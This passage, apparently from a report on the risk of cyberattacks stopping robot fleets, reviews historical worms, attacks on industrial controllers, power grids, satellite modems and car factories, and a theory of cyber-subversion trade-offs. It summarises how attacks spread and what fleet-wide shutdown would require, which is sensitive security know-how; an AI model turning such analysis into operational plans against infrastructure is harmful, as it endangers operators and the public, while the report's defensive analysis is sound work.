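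On 2 November 1988, a graduate student named Robert Morris released a worm on the internet. The internet then connected about 60,000 computers, mostly at universities and research centres. The worm's first known run was at Cornell University at about 5 pm (Spafford, 1991, *The Internet Worm Incident*). It exploited flaws in two common network programs, guessed weak passwords, and used lists of trusted computers that could log in without a password. It could infect only two types of computer, both running Berkeley versions of the Unix operating system.

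The worm had no instructions to destroy anything. It was supposed to check for other copies of itself and limit the number on each computer, but one copy in seven skipped the check, so copies piled up until some computers could do no other work. Spafford records that Princeton's main computer crashed with 68 programs waiting to run, while such machines normally had fewer than 10.

GAO (1989), the US Congress's audit office, found that nobody had made an official estimate of how many computers the worm infected. The figure often repeated in the press, 6,000 computers or a tenth of the internet, reportedly came from MIT, which thought that 10% of its own machines had the worm, and someone then applied that percentage to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network put the total at 1,000 to 3,000.

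Infection rates varied enormously between sites, so one university was a poor sample. The worm tried 210 times to infect machines at the University of Pennsylvania, but none were susceptible. At SRI, a Californian research institute, it infected between a third and a half of more than 120 machines. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) quotes a message saying that the worm had reached most of Stanford's roughly 2,500 Unix machines. If that is true, Stanford alone had more infected machines than the Harvard researcher's lower figure for the whole internet.

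Programmers at Berkeley sent out a fix within about 12 hours, but it closed only one of the worm's routes, and Purdue University found that the worm reinfected machines with the fix. Complete fixes followed that night, and most sites were clean by Friday evening, two days after the outbreak began.

Many sites switched off their email to keep the worm out, which may have slowed recovery. Eichin and Rochlis call this a serious mistake, because the instructions for stopping the worm also travelled by email. One accurate warning, posted at 3:34 am on the first night, took about 20 hours to get past a single mail relay. A robot operator who disconnects a fleet to stop a worm would have the same problem if the fix had to come over that connection.

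The cost was mainly staff time. The Harvard researcher estimated total losses at $100,000 to $10 million. eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* cites court documents for a cost of $200 to $53,000 per site, but GAO reports that one NASA centre estimated its loss at $72,500.

### ILOVEYOU

The ILOVEYOU outbreak of 4 May 2000 depended on people opening an email attachment that looked like a love letter. On a Windows computer, the attachment ran a script that overwrote photographs and other files, then sent the same email to everyone in the user's Outlook address book.

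Press accounts commonly report tens of millions of infected computers and several billion dollars in losses. These figures are extrapolations, because nobody could count the infected computers directly. The disruption to email is more certain. The Pentagon, the British Parliament and others temporarily shut down their mail systems.

Within hours, antivirus companies released updates that detected the script. Administrators also blocked the attachment, and most organisations had their email back within days, but anyone without a backup permanently lost the overwritten files.

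### Conficker and Mirai

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed a month earlier. Later versions also spread through USB sticks and weak passwords. Every infected computer regularly contacted a changing list of web addresses for instructions, so researchers registered some of those addresses and counted the computers that connected. Estimates ranged from about 5 million to 15 million. The count was uncertain because, as with Code Red, a computer's IP address could change, and a whole office could share one.

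Conficker's controllers did little with this botnet. In April 2009 they used part of it to install a spam program and fake antivirus software. The worm still caused trouble for organisations that had to remove it. According to press reports, some French navy fighters stayed on the ground in January 2009 because their crews could not download flight plans from an infected network. The aircraft themselves were not infected.

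A group of companies and researchers contained the Conficker worm by registering or blocking the addresses it generated before its controllers could use them, even after a new version began generating 50,000 a day. This cut off the controllers but did not remove the worm from infected computers, and hundreds of thousands still had it more than five years later.

Mirai, which appeared in August 2016, is more relevant to robots because it infected cameras, routers and video recorders, many of which run Linux, as many robots do. It tried to log in with about 60 factory-set username and password pairs. Researchers watching traffic to unused internet addresses found that it infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and about 600,000 at its peak in late November.

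The infected devices mostly kept working, and their owners rarely noticed. Mirai's controllers used them to flood other computers with traffic. On 21 October 2016, one such flood hit Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and made Twitter, Netflix and many other services unreachable for hours. Restarting a camera removed Mirai, but the camera could be infected again within minutes if the owner kept the old password. The three Americans who wrote Mirai pleaded guilty in 2017, but they had already published the code, and other people's versions kept spreading.

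One of those versions disabled far more devices than it infected. In November 2016 it attacked the routers of customers of Deutsche Telekom, a German internet provider with roughly 20 million customers. It failed to break in, but about 900,000 routers crashed or lost their connection. The company released new firmware, and most customers were back online within about two days.

### WannaCry

WannaCry was a worm that carried ransomware. It began spreading on 12 May 2017, using an exploit that unknown hackers had stolen from the US National Security Agency and published a month earlier. Microsoft had released a fix in March. The worm encrypted each computer's files and displayed a message demanding $300 or more for the decryption key.

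Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that WannaCry had over 200,000 victims in about 150 countries, and later estimates were higher. A British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, stopped most of the spread within hours by registering a web address he had found in the worm's code. He didn't know at first that the worm was designed to stop if that address existed. Registering it did not decrypt the computers that WannaCry had already encrypted.

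English hospitals needed about a week to recover. Government auditors found that the attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run the hospitals, but only 34 of those had infected computers. The other 46 lost service for reasons such as shutting down their own systems as a precaution. Apollo Go similarly suspended its whole Wuhan service.

### NotPetya

NotPetya did much more damage. It combined the two fastest routes described earlier, a poisoned update and a worm. Attackers broke into the servers of the company that makes M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many firms in Ukraine used to file taxes. On 27 June 2017, M.E.Doc's update service delivered the attackers' code to customers. The United States and Britain later blamed Russian military intelligence for the attack.

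#### From one office to the whole company

The update reached only companies that used M.E.Doc, but many of them had offices abroad. BreachExchange's *Maersk Reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 Servers to Recover From NotPetya Attack* explains that the code travelled between offices through VPNs, the encrypted links that join a company's networks. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, had M.E.Doc on a computer in its Odessa office, and according to Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Petya Ransomware Cyber-Attack on Maersk*, the infection spread from there across its whole network.

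NotPetya spread within a network using the same stolen exploit as WannaCry. It also collected passwords from the memory of each infected computer and used them to log in to others. If an administrator had recently logged in to a computer that lacked Microsoft's fix, NotPetya could therefore spread from it to a thousand computers that had the fix. It reportedly took down one Ukrainian bank's network in 45 seconds.

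NotPetya then encrypted the index that a computer needs to find its files and showed a ransom demand. Paying was useless because the program had no working way to return the decryption key. Researchers therefore generally regard NotPetya as a data-destroying weapon disguised as ransomware.

#### Ships without paperwork

Maersk kept control of its ships, but BTW Media reports that the company lost its booking systems, cargo information and terminal gate systems, so staff could not easily tell which container a truck had come to collect. Port Economics, Management and Policy counts 17 affected terminals, including ones in Rotterdam, Los Angeles and Mumbai's main container port. Some stopped and others slowed severely. Two days after the attack, Fortune's *Global Shipping Giant Maersk Is Reeling From the Ransomware Fallout* (2017) reported that it was still affecting shipping, and a day later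 several ports had only partly restored their gate services.

Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said that the company had no IT for ten days. Staff processed containers by hand, and he said volume fell by only 20%. They could keep the terminals running because they knew the work and could telephone customers. Driverless delivery robots could not keep working this way without their order system.

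#### Rebuilding

Snabe said that Maersk installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in those ten days, work he would normally expect to take six months, according to iTnews' *Maersk had to reinstall all IT systems after NotPetya infection*. Deloitte, which helped with the work, says in *Delivering sustainable transformation* that over 60,000 PCs were infected and the rebuild took five weeks. Maersk may have restored its essential systems in ten days and needed five weeks for the rest, but neither account explains the difference.

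Maersk nearly lost its backups too. Its network depended on about 150 servers that held staff accounts and permissions, and each server backed up the others by keeping a copy of their data. According to a later reconstruction in the magazine Wired, NotPetya wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected before the attack. Staff flew its data to England. Geer and colleagues had warned in 2003 about this weakness in backups.

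#### What it cost

Maersk told investors to expect a loss of $200 million to $300 million, according to Security Affairs' *Maersk chair revealed its company reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 Servers*. The drug company Merck and FedEx's European delivery business each lost several hundred million dollars. The usual figure for worldwide losses is $10 billion, a White House estimate with no published calculation.

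Nobody has a good count of the infected machines either. Microsoft's early figure, based on computers that reported to it, was under 20,000 worldwide. Maersk alone says it reinstalled more than twice that many PCs. It may have reinstalled some as a precaution, but Microsoft's figure was probably still far too low.

The outbreak ended mostly because NotPetya, unlike WannaCry, did not search the whole internet for new computers to infect, so it did not spread beyond the networks it had entered. Ukrainian police seized M.E.Doc's servers a week later.

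### Worms in software packages

Since 2025, the largest self-spreading attacks have targeted software developers. Most have involved npm, a public library of ready-made pieces of JavaScript code called packages. Installing an infected package runs a hidden script that searches the developer's computer for digital keys. If the script finds a key for publishing on npm, it adds itself to every package that the developer can publish. It then spreads to other developers who install those packages.

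The first big outbreak came in September 2025, caused by a worm researchers called Shai-Hulud. On 16 September, Krebs on Security (2025), a journalist's blog, counted at least 187 infected npm packages, including some from CrowdStrike. A week later, CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) reported over 500. The outbreak ended when npm removed the infected packages, and npm then tightened its publishing rules, according to TAG Security's *Shai-Hulud Self-Replicating Worm*.

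A new version appeared in November. CyberScoop's *Shai-Hulud worm returns stronger and more automated than ever before* reports that in less than a day it infected almost 500 packages and exposed more than 26,000 code repositories, the online folders where developers keep their work.

#### The outbreaks of 2026

In April 2026, The Hacker News reported another worm that spread with stolen npm keys. On 11 May, attackers published 84 poisoned files in six minutes. By the end of the day, Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, had found the worm in 169 npm packages. The worm had also reached PyPI, the equivalent library for Python, a language robot developers use heavily. Somebody published the worm's source code the next day, and copycats soon followed.

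The ChainDrop outbreak in August was larger. *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026), on a Russian Linux site, counts 2,212 malicious releases of 444 packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reports a much higher count from the security company Aikido. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, reports that people normally install the affected packages over two billion times a month. That figure measures the packages' popularity. The number of computers that installed a poisoned version is unknown, but certainly far smaller.

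Digital signatures might not have stopped ChainDrop. Microsoft explains that the worm could publish through a developer's own automated release system, so an infected package could carry valid proof of where it came from. A robot that accepts only signed updates could likewise accept an infected one if a worm got into the maker's release system before the signing step.

Recovery from these worms is slow because the attacker may have stolen every key on an infected computer. Microsoft advises companies to use a clean computer to replace the keys, and to rebuild any software that the infected one helped produce. Some versions can do further damage if the owner cancels a stolen key, which is the obvious first step. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) describes one that could wipe the user's files in response.

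Defenders' reaction times have varied widely. In the case Mishcon de Reya describes, researchers detected a poisoned package on 8 October 2026, about 11 minutes after its release. The package averages 12,000 downloads a week, so it would have been downloaded about 13 times before then. But *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September npm's new malware scanning missed a version of Shai-Hulud that researchers already knew. IlSoftware.it's *GitHub, il malware si nasconde dove la ricerca non guarda* reports that another worm, which researchers discovered in October, had probably been active since July. It hid in files too large for GitHub, the main site for sharing code, to include in searches.

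Trent (2026) argues in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* that such outbreaks have become ordinary. The number of cases supports this, but so far they have mainly led to theft. None of these accounts mentions a stopped robot or a shutdown on the scale of Maersk's. The danger to robots is indirect, since one stolen key might give an attacker access to a robot maker's update server.

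### Did any outbreak disable most of a large population?

The table compares the outbreaks. Where nobody counted the machines at risk, the share is a rough calculation or unknown.

| Outbreak | Estimated reach | Share of exposed machines | Time to peak | Time to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, 1988 | 1,000–6,000 computers | About 2–10% of the internet | Under a day | 2 days at most sites |
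| ILOVEYOU, 2000 | Tens of millions of computers, never counted | Unknown | About a day | Days for email, never for some files |
| Conficker, 2008 | 5–15 million computers | Roughly 1% of PCs | Months | Years for some machines |
| Mirai, 2016 | 600,000 devices | Unknown | Nearly 4 months | Minutes to restart, but reinfection was common |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Over 200,000 computers | Well under 1% of PCs | Under a day | About a week in English hospitals |
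| NotPetya at Maersk, 2017 | 45,000–60,000 PCs | Nearly all the company's PCs | Hours | 10 days to 5 weeks |
| npm worm, May 2026 | 169 packages | Under 0.01% of npm packages | About a day | Unknown |

No internet-wide outbreak disabled most of the internet's computers, even for an hour. Slammer reached over 90% of the computers it could infect, but those were a tiny fraction of the computers on the internet, and restarting an infected computer removed the worm. Conficker and Mirai infected huge numbers of machines but left nearly all of them running, because a botnet is useful only while its machines work.

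Attacks have done more complete damage inside single organisations. Maersk had to replace practically its whole computer system after NotPetya, which did similar damage at other companies. Among simple devices, the most complete case may be an attack on one US internet provider in October 2023. Lumen, a network company, reported that malicious code permanently disabled over 600,000 home routers in three days, about half of the provider's modems, and that they had to be replaced. Lumen could not tell how the attackers first got in and found no sign that the code spread from router to router, so this was probably not a worm.

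A robot fleet with a single owner is more like Maersk or that provider than like the whole internet. If we use the invented costs from earlier, set q to nearly 1, and assume that a destroyed machine takes 60 days to replace, the break-even point is about 2,430 machines for a ten-day recovery and about 690 for a five-week recovery. Robots scattered around a city might take longer to restore than Maersk's office computers did.

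### Why internet-wide worms became rarer

Code Red and Slammer could connect directly to most of the computers they attacked. In 2004 Microsoft turned on the Windows firewall by default, which blocked many such connections, and home routers increasingly blocked them too. Automatic updates also fixed flaws on millions of computers whose owners would never have installed an update themselves. Some experts told eWeek that the internet had become too varied for a single worm to infect much of it.

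Criminals also found that they could make more money by choosing their victims. WannaCry's victims paid about $140,000 in total, or roughly 70 cents for each of 200,000 infected computers, and police and intelligence agencies pursued its makers. In 2024 a single American company, Change Healthcare, paid a ransomware gang $22 million. Gangs that choose their victims can study how much each one can afford, and they have no reason to attack millions of people who will never pay.

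These changes protect well-maintained PCs better than neglected robots. A cheap robot may stop getting updates when its maker loses interest, and Hypershell was not following up on reports of flaws in its exoskeleton. A home firewall doesn't protect a Hookii lawnmower that has its own mobile connection. Mobile networks often block incoming connections, which would stop a worm like Mirai from reaching many robots directly, but the robots still connect to their makers' servers.

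Criminals' preference for targeted extortion may even increase the danger to commercial fleets, because operators lose income while their robots stand still. States have different motives. NotPetya's makers, for example, apparently did not care whether anyone paid.

### The outbreaks nobody remembers

Lists of famous outbreaks leave out the attacks that failed to spread. *Relying on the Kindness of Machines?* (Eshelman and Derrick, 2015), a US military journal article about the dangers of autonomous software, cites ILOVEYOU, Code Red and the 2004 email worm MyDoom as precedents. It does not mention the many viruses and worms that infected a few computers and died out. Estimating q from its examples would give a figure far too high for a typical attack.

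Earlier versions of WannaCry reached only a handful of organisations in the months before May 2017. The May version was much the same except that it included a stolen exploit, which its makers had not developed and which accounted for most of the difference in spread.

The estimates have a similar bias, because people tend to repeat the largest number. The figure of 6,000 computers infected by the Morris worm is much better known than the Harvard researcher's estimate of 1,000 to 3,000. But the record also leaves out some successes. A worm that stays quiet, like the one that probably went unnoticed on GitHub from July to October 2026, is recorded only if somebody finds it.

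## When have cyberattacks stopped or damaged physical machinery?

The largest outbreaks mostly hit office computers, and machinery stopped only where people needed those computers to run it, as in the ports that NotPetya slowed. A smaller number of attackers have targeted machinery on purpose. Some reached the controller, the small industrial computer that controls a motor, valve or switch. Others cut off a service that the machines or their operators needed, without attacking the machines themselves. Robot fleets are exposed to both kinds of attack, which have had quite different results.

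### Stuxnet

The best-known attack on controllers is Stuxnet, the US-Israeli worm aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's centrifuges spun uranium gas at very high speed to separate its lighter and heavier forms. The control computers had no network connection to the outside (an air gap), so the worm probably got in on a USB stick. It copied itself between Windows computers until it found one that engineers used to program a specific arrangement of Siemens controllers. It then changed the controllers' instructions and showed the operators readings that looked normal.

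An early version of Stuxnet closed valves on centrifuges. It was apparently active by late 2007 and targeted six of the 18 groups in a block, or roughly 984 of about 2,952 centrifuges, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). It could have damaged many of them without breaking enough to make the operators suspicious. A later version ran the centrifuge motors too fast for about 15 minutes, waited nearly four weeks, and then slowed them almost to a standstill for 50 minutes.

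Nobody outside Iran knows exactly how many centrifuges Stuxnet broke. The usual figure of 1,000 comes from *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010). The Christian Science Monitor reports that international inspectors had counted 8,692 installed centrifuges in November 2009, and that Iran had disconnected about 1,000 by the following February. Albright and colleagues thought this was more breakage than expected, but centrifuges of this type often failed anyway, so Stuxnet's role is an inference.

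If the inference is right, the attack disabled about 11% of the plant's machines. The same institute later concluded, in a report quoted by Iran Times, that Stuxnet slowed the plant's expansion but did not delay the build-up of enriched uranium. The loss may still have mattered, because Iran may have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges. It had already deployed 9,000 and lost about 1,000 to ordinary breakdowns, so replacing another 1,000 would have used between a fifth and a half of the remaining materials.

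### Power cuts in Ukraine

The most detailed timeline of the Ukrainian attacks is in *The Subversive Trilemma*, a 2021 article by the security researcher Maschmeyer. On 12 May 2014, Sandworm, a hacking group in Russian military intelligence, sent emails with an infected attachment to employees of Ukrainian power companies. Somebody opened one, and the hackers then needed about five months to get from the office network to the control systems and another fourteen to learn how to operate them.

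On 23 December 2015, attackers used the control software of Ukrainian power companies to disconnect about 30 substations. They also flooded the companies' phone lines with calls, and 90 minutes later they tried to delete the data on the affected computers. About 230,000 people lost power. Staff switched to manual control and restored it within six hours.

The damage to the companies lasted much longer than six hours. The hackers had also overwritten the firmware in devices that connected the substations to the control rooms, and more than two months later staff still had to operate some switches by hand. The companies were lucky to have equipment that people could operate that way. The hackers also had some luck, because according to Maschmeyer all the companies had discovered the intrusion months earlier and had not acted on it.

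Sandworm attacked again on 17 December 2016, this time with a program that operated the switches automatically. It cut off one large substation near Kyiv just before midnight, and the grid company restored power in 75 minutes. The program also sent commands to disable protective relays, which disconnect equipment before an overload damages it. Disabling them might have caused lasting damage, but the commands never reached the relays because the hackers had missed that the equipment reversed the order of the numbers in network addresses.

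Later attackers needed less time. In October 2022 Sandworm opened switches at another Ukrainian substation while Russian missiles were hitting the power system. Mandiant, the security company that investigated, thought the group had broken in about four months earlier, but did not say how many people lost power. In January 2024 somebody sent false commands to heating controllers in Lviv. Dragos reported that this left more than 600 apartment buildings without heating for almost two days in freezing weather.

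### Triton

The attackers who hit the Saudi plant with Triton in 2017 had reportedly been in the company's network since 2014. They targeted the safety controllers, a separate set of computers that shut the plant down if, for example, pressure rises too high. Staff had left the key switches on these controllers in the position that allows reprogramming, so the attackers could load their own code over the network.

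One safety controller tripped in June 2017 and stopped part of the plant. Engineers treated it as an equipment fault. In August more controllers tripped, and investigators found the Triton malware. Each controller runs the same program on several processors and checks that they agree. When the attackers' code failed such a check, the controllers went into their safe state and shut down the process. The US Justice Department later charged an employee of a Russian government research institute over the attack. Its public account lists two emergency shutdowns but not how long they lasted.

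The attackers almost certainly caused the shutdowns by mistake. If Dragos is right about their aims, they wanted the plant to keep running without its safety system, but after three years of work they made it shut down safely. Triton is encouraging for anyone who only wants to stop a machine, because clumsy tampering with a well-designed safety system is likely to shut the machine down.

### Poland, December 2025

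On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, as well as a manufacturer and two plants that produce heat and electricity. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, the attackers entered the farms' networks through internet-facing firewalls that required only a password. Operators often use the same account and password at several sites, so one stolen password may have given the attackers access to many farms.

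The attackers targeted the devices that connect each farm to the grid operator. They loaded corrupted firmware onto some, which made them restart endlessly, and deleted all the files on others. Many still had their factory passwords. Some could have checked the signature on new firmware, but nobody had switched this feature on, and it had a flaw that would have let the attackers bypass it anyway.

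The grid operators could no longer control the farms remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska believes the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation too. Even if they had stopped all 30 farms, the Polish grid would have remained stable.

The larger heat and power plant supplies almost half a million customers. Intruders had been in its network since at least March 2025, though investigators could not confirm that the same group was there throughout. The intruders tried to wipe the company's computers, but its security software blocked the wiping program.

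#### From a wind farm to a steam turbine

The smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, is the more relevant case for robots. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes how the attackers reached it from a wind farm with a different owner. Both sites had modems on a private mobile network managed by the grid operator. The network was closed to the public internet, but any device on it could contact any other.

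The attackers broke into the wind farm's modem and began searching the private network on 18 December. They found a controller at the heating plant that still had its factory password and used it to enter the plant's own network. On 29 December, they switched the plant's Siemens controllers to "stop" and set a new password to keep the staff from restarting them. The steam turbine and the system that treats water for the process both stopped.

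Staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, starting at about 7:30 a.m. while the attackers were still in the network. The outage was short enough that no customer lost heat. The attackers had also tried to reach several motor drives but used the wrong port number. Before leaving, they disabled the controller they had come in through, and investigators could recover nothing from it.

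According to the news site The Record, the operators first blamed a contractor who was doing maintenance that day. They mentioned the stoppage to the authorities only for their information, and it took more than three months to establish what had happened. Other unexplained stoppages may therefore also have been attacks that are missing from the public record.

If a robot maker puts its fleet on a private mobile network configured like the Polish one, a single compromised robot could contact all the others. A worm could then spread easily between them through connections that public mobile networks often block. CERT Polska found this configuration common in Poland and believes other countries use it widely.

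Investigators disagree about who was responsible. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska blames a group linked to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, while Dragos and the security company ESET attribute the attack with moderate confidence to a different group, Sandworm.

### Viasat: 5,800 turbines out of contact

On 24 February 2022, the morning Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers cut off tens of thousands of satellite modems, including most of the active ones in Ukraine and a substantial number elsewhere in Europe. Viasat, the American company that owned the network, says they got in through a misconfigured VPN and reached the part of the network that manages modems. From there they sent legitimate management commands to many modems at once, overwriting data the modems needed to connect. Large numbers of modems dropped off the network over about 45 minutes. The satellite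 was unharmed.

Viasat at first reported finding no misuse of its software-update process. According to later accounts, within hours of breaking in, the attackers moved to a server that delivered updates to the modems and used it to send a program that wiped the modems' memory. Either way, the modems carried out the instructions because they came from a trusted computer.

The Record reports that the network had more than 100,000 customers. Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems, so q, the share of machines the attack disabled, was probably somewhat under a third. A factory reset would have repaired a modem, but Viasat judged that replacing it was often the quickest way to get a customer back online.

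Some of these modems connected wind farms to Enercon, a German turbine maker. Reuters' *Satellite outage knocks out thousands of Enercon's wind turbines* (2022) gives the company's figure of 5,800 turbines, with a total capacity of 11 gigawatts. Enercon said they were in central Europe, though news reports often place them all in Germany. In a statement carried by EVWind, a wind-industry site, Enercon said the turbines kept running and regulated themselves automatically. The company could no longer monitor or control them remotely, which would have mattered if one had developed a fault.

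Technicians had to restore the connections farm by farm. Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines after disruption* reports that 677 wind farms were back online about four weeks after the attack. EVWind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online following disruption* reports 1,217 by 19 April, nearly eight weeks after the attack. Overwriting a few bytes in a modem left some of these turbines out of contact for almost as long as the 60 days that the invented cost example allowed for replacing a destroyed machine.

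American and European officials say the attack was meant to disrupt communication within Ukraine's government and armed forces. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, soon afterwards described a huge loss of communications, but later said that the army mainly used landlines and had backup links. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Statement by a Foreign Office Spokesperson on the cyber attack* (2022) attributes the attack to Russia and mentions disrupted maintenance in the German wind industry, which was presumably a side effect.

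### Jaguar Land Rover: no cars for five weeks

A car factory depends much more on its computers than a wind turbine does. At the end of August 2025, hackers broke into Jaguar Land Rover, Britain's largest carmaker, and the company shut down its systems to contain the attack. Its factories could no longer order parts, schedule work or register finished cars. Production stopped in Britain and abroad, and restarted in stages from 8 October.

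The company reported £196 million in direct costs for that quarter and a loss of £485 million before tax and exceptional items, which the attack only partly caused. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that rates such events for insurers, used a model to estimate the cost to the economy at £1.9 billion, and counted over 5,000 affected organisations, many of them suppliers. The company did not report damage to the robots on its assembly lines, which stood idle because the systems around them were off.

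Jaguar Land Rover has not said publicly how the hackers got into its systems or how long they were there. The company switched off the systems itself, so it is unclear how much of the stoppage the hackers caused directly.

Cyberattacks have twice disrupted petrol stations across Iran by disabling a service they share. Most drivers pay with a government card that gives them subsidised fuel. In October 2021 an attack on the card system disrupted all of the country's roughly 4,300 stations, and some took more than a week to return to normal. In December 2023 a second attack hit about 70% of stations, according to the oil minister. The pumps still worked, and staff could sell fuel at full price after switching them to manual operation. The group Predatory Sparrow claimed both attacks. It also said it had deliberately spared some stations in 2023, though only the group has said so.

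### Drones and tractors

Almost all reported attacks on drone makers come from the war in Ukraine, and most of the reports rely on the attackers' own claims. In February 2024 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said it had disabled the servers supporting a program that Russian troops used to adapt Chinese DJI drones for combat. It claimed that operators could no longer send video to their command posts. In July 2025 the agency and two hacker groups said they had destroyed 47 terabytes of data at Gaskar, a Russian drone maker, and paralysed its production. Outsiders cannot easily inspect Russian drone factories to check such claims, and both sides have reasons to exaggerate or deny the damage.

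There is better evidence for an attack on 1001, an unofficial Russian firmware that removes the factory limits on DJI drones, because its own developers reported the attack in July 2025. Someone had broken into the servers that send the firmware to the terminals soldiers use to prepare new drones. The developers told users to disconnect the terminals but said the firmware was intact. If so, drones that already had the firmware could still fly, and the attack only delayed the preparation of new ones.

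The case that most resembles stopping a fleet of robots did not involve a hacker. In spring 2022 Russian troops took 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol. CNN, citing an unnamed local businessman, reported that some travelled over 700 miles to Chechnya, where the thieves could not start them. Someone had locked the machines remotely and was tracking them by satellite. The thieves were apparently looking for a way around the lock, and could still sell the machines for parts.

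SpaceX and the Ukrainian government did something similar on a larger scale in February 2026 by restricting Starlink in Ukraine to registered terminals. Ukraine's defence ministry said this cut off the terminals that Russian forces had been using, including some on drones.

### Maschmeyer's trade-off

Maschmeyer wants to explain why cyberattacks have achieved so little for the states that carry them out. He treats them as subversion, which means secretly exploiting flaws in a system that others designed. Spies in an enemy's institutions do the same, and he thinks spies and cyberattackers both face a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. Speed is the time from the start of an operation to its effect. Intensity is how badly the attack affects each target and how many targets it hits. Control covers both the system and the consequences of the attack, including those for bystanders.

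Maschmeyer concludes that attackers can maximise at most two of speed, reach and precision. His evidence is five Russian operations in Ukraine, four of them by Sandworm. Attackers who hurry have less time to study the system, so they make more mistakes. Reaching more computers raises the chance that an owner notices, and discovery usually ends the operation because the victim can delete the malicious code and fix the flaw. Precise effects take more time and usually mean fewer targets.

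| Operation | Preparation | Reach | How it fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2–3 months | One agency's computers | Staff restored them from backups before the vote |
| Power cut, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people | Power back within 6 hours |
| Power cut, 2016 | 31 months | One large substation | Power back in 75 minutes, attempt at damage failed |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Perhaps 500,000 computers in Ukraine | Spread to 65 countries, including Russia |
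| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 targets | Little effect on anyone |

The makers of BadRabbit, a successor to NotPetya, kept it from spreading by itself. It fits the theory well, since they had more control but took longer to prepare and had a much smaller effect. NotPetya was the only one of the five with a measurable effect on the balance of power, cutting Ukraine's economic output in 2017 by around 0.5%. Maschmeyer argues that NotPetya's makers had lost control of it and hadn't planned for the American sanctions and criminal charges that followed. The figure of 500,000 computers comes from one anonymous expert.

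The power cuts support the theory less clearly. The 31 months of preparation for the 2016 attack include the 19 before the 2015 attack, so the new work took about a year. Maschmeyer also rates the 2016 attack as more intense because of what its program could have done, but the attack had less effect than the 2015 one despite Sandworm's longer preparation. Five operations against one country by largely the same people are also a small sample.

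Healey (2022) objects in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* that the argument ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) accepts in his reply, *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, that states can use cyberattacks in many settings, but maintains that the trade-off applies wherever an attack relies on secretly exploiting a system. He adds that such attacks become less effective as their goal becomes more urgent and important.

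### Do attacks on shared services escape the trade-off?

The attacks on controllers mostly fit this trade-off. Stuxnet took five years to develop, by Maschmeyer's account, and did precise damage to a limited number of machines, but it spread far beyond Natanz, which is how a Belarusian antivirus company found it. At the smaller Polish plant, the attackers spent eleven days inside the private network and caused a short stoppage and several errors. Sandworm's October 2022 attack in Ukraine took about four months, down from 19 months for an earlier one. This shows that the trade-off limits what a group can do at a given level of skill, but that groups can improve with practice.

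The Viasat attack is the hardest case for the theory to explain. It was large and came on the morning of the invasion, and the attackers seem to have needed only hours between entering the management network and disabling the modems. They did not have to study 30,000 modems one by one, because the modems were alike and already received commands from the same place. The attackers must have studied the modems beforehand, though how long they prepared is not public, so the whole operation may have taken much longer than those few hours.

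The attackers gave up control over who was harmed. The modems that failed included those of households and wind farms in countries that Russia was not invading, which is a concern for a state that wants to avoid a wider conflict. But every robot connected to a company's fleet server belongs to that fleet, so an attacker who wants to stop all of them would harm no bystanders except the people who depend on the robots. The loss of control that Maschmeyer describes would matter very little to that attacker.

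Attacks on shared services have a different weakness, because their effect depends on how much the machines need the service. Enercon's turbines kept turning without their modems, the Polish wind farms kept generating, and the Iranian pumps worked again once staff switched them over, but Jaguar Land Rover's factories could not build cars without their ordering systems. To be sure of stopping robots that can work for a while without their servers, an attacker would need control of a shared computer that can send the robots a command they will obey, as the modem managers could at Viasat.

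The locked tractors and the disconnected Starlink terminals are exceptions to the trade-off. Whoever sent those commands acted quickly, affected the machines they meant to, and kept control throughout. They did not need secrecy, because they already had the authority to switch the machines off. An attacker who steals that authority has to stay hidden only until they send the command.

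## How much protection comes from working offline and from better design?

An attacker who has stolen the authority to switch machines off still needs a connection to send the command. Cutting the network won't stop a machine that senses, decides and moves using only its own computers. This is the most serious objection to the claim that attacking shared computers is easier than overpowering the machines. The war in Ukraine has tested the objection in practice, because jamming broke so many radio links that both armies turned to drones that could work without them.

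### Drones that do without radio

In 2024 Russian troops began using small attack drones that unwind a fibre-optic cable behind them as they fly, and Ukraine soon copied the idea. The cable, typically 10 to 20 kilometres long, carries the pilot's commands and the drone's video, so radio jamming has no effect on it. The spool takes up weight that could go to explosives, and the cable can snag on a tree or break. These drones still depend completely on a pilot.

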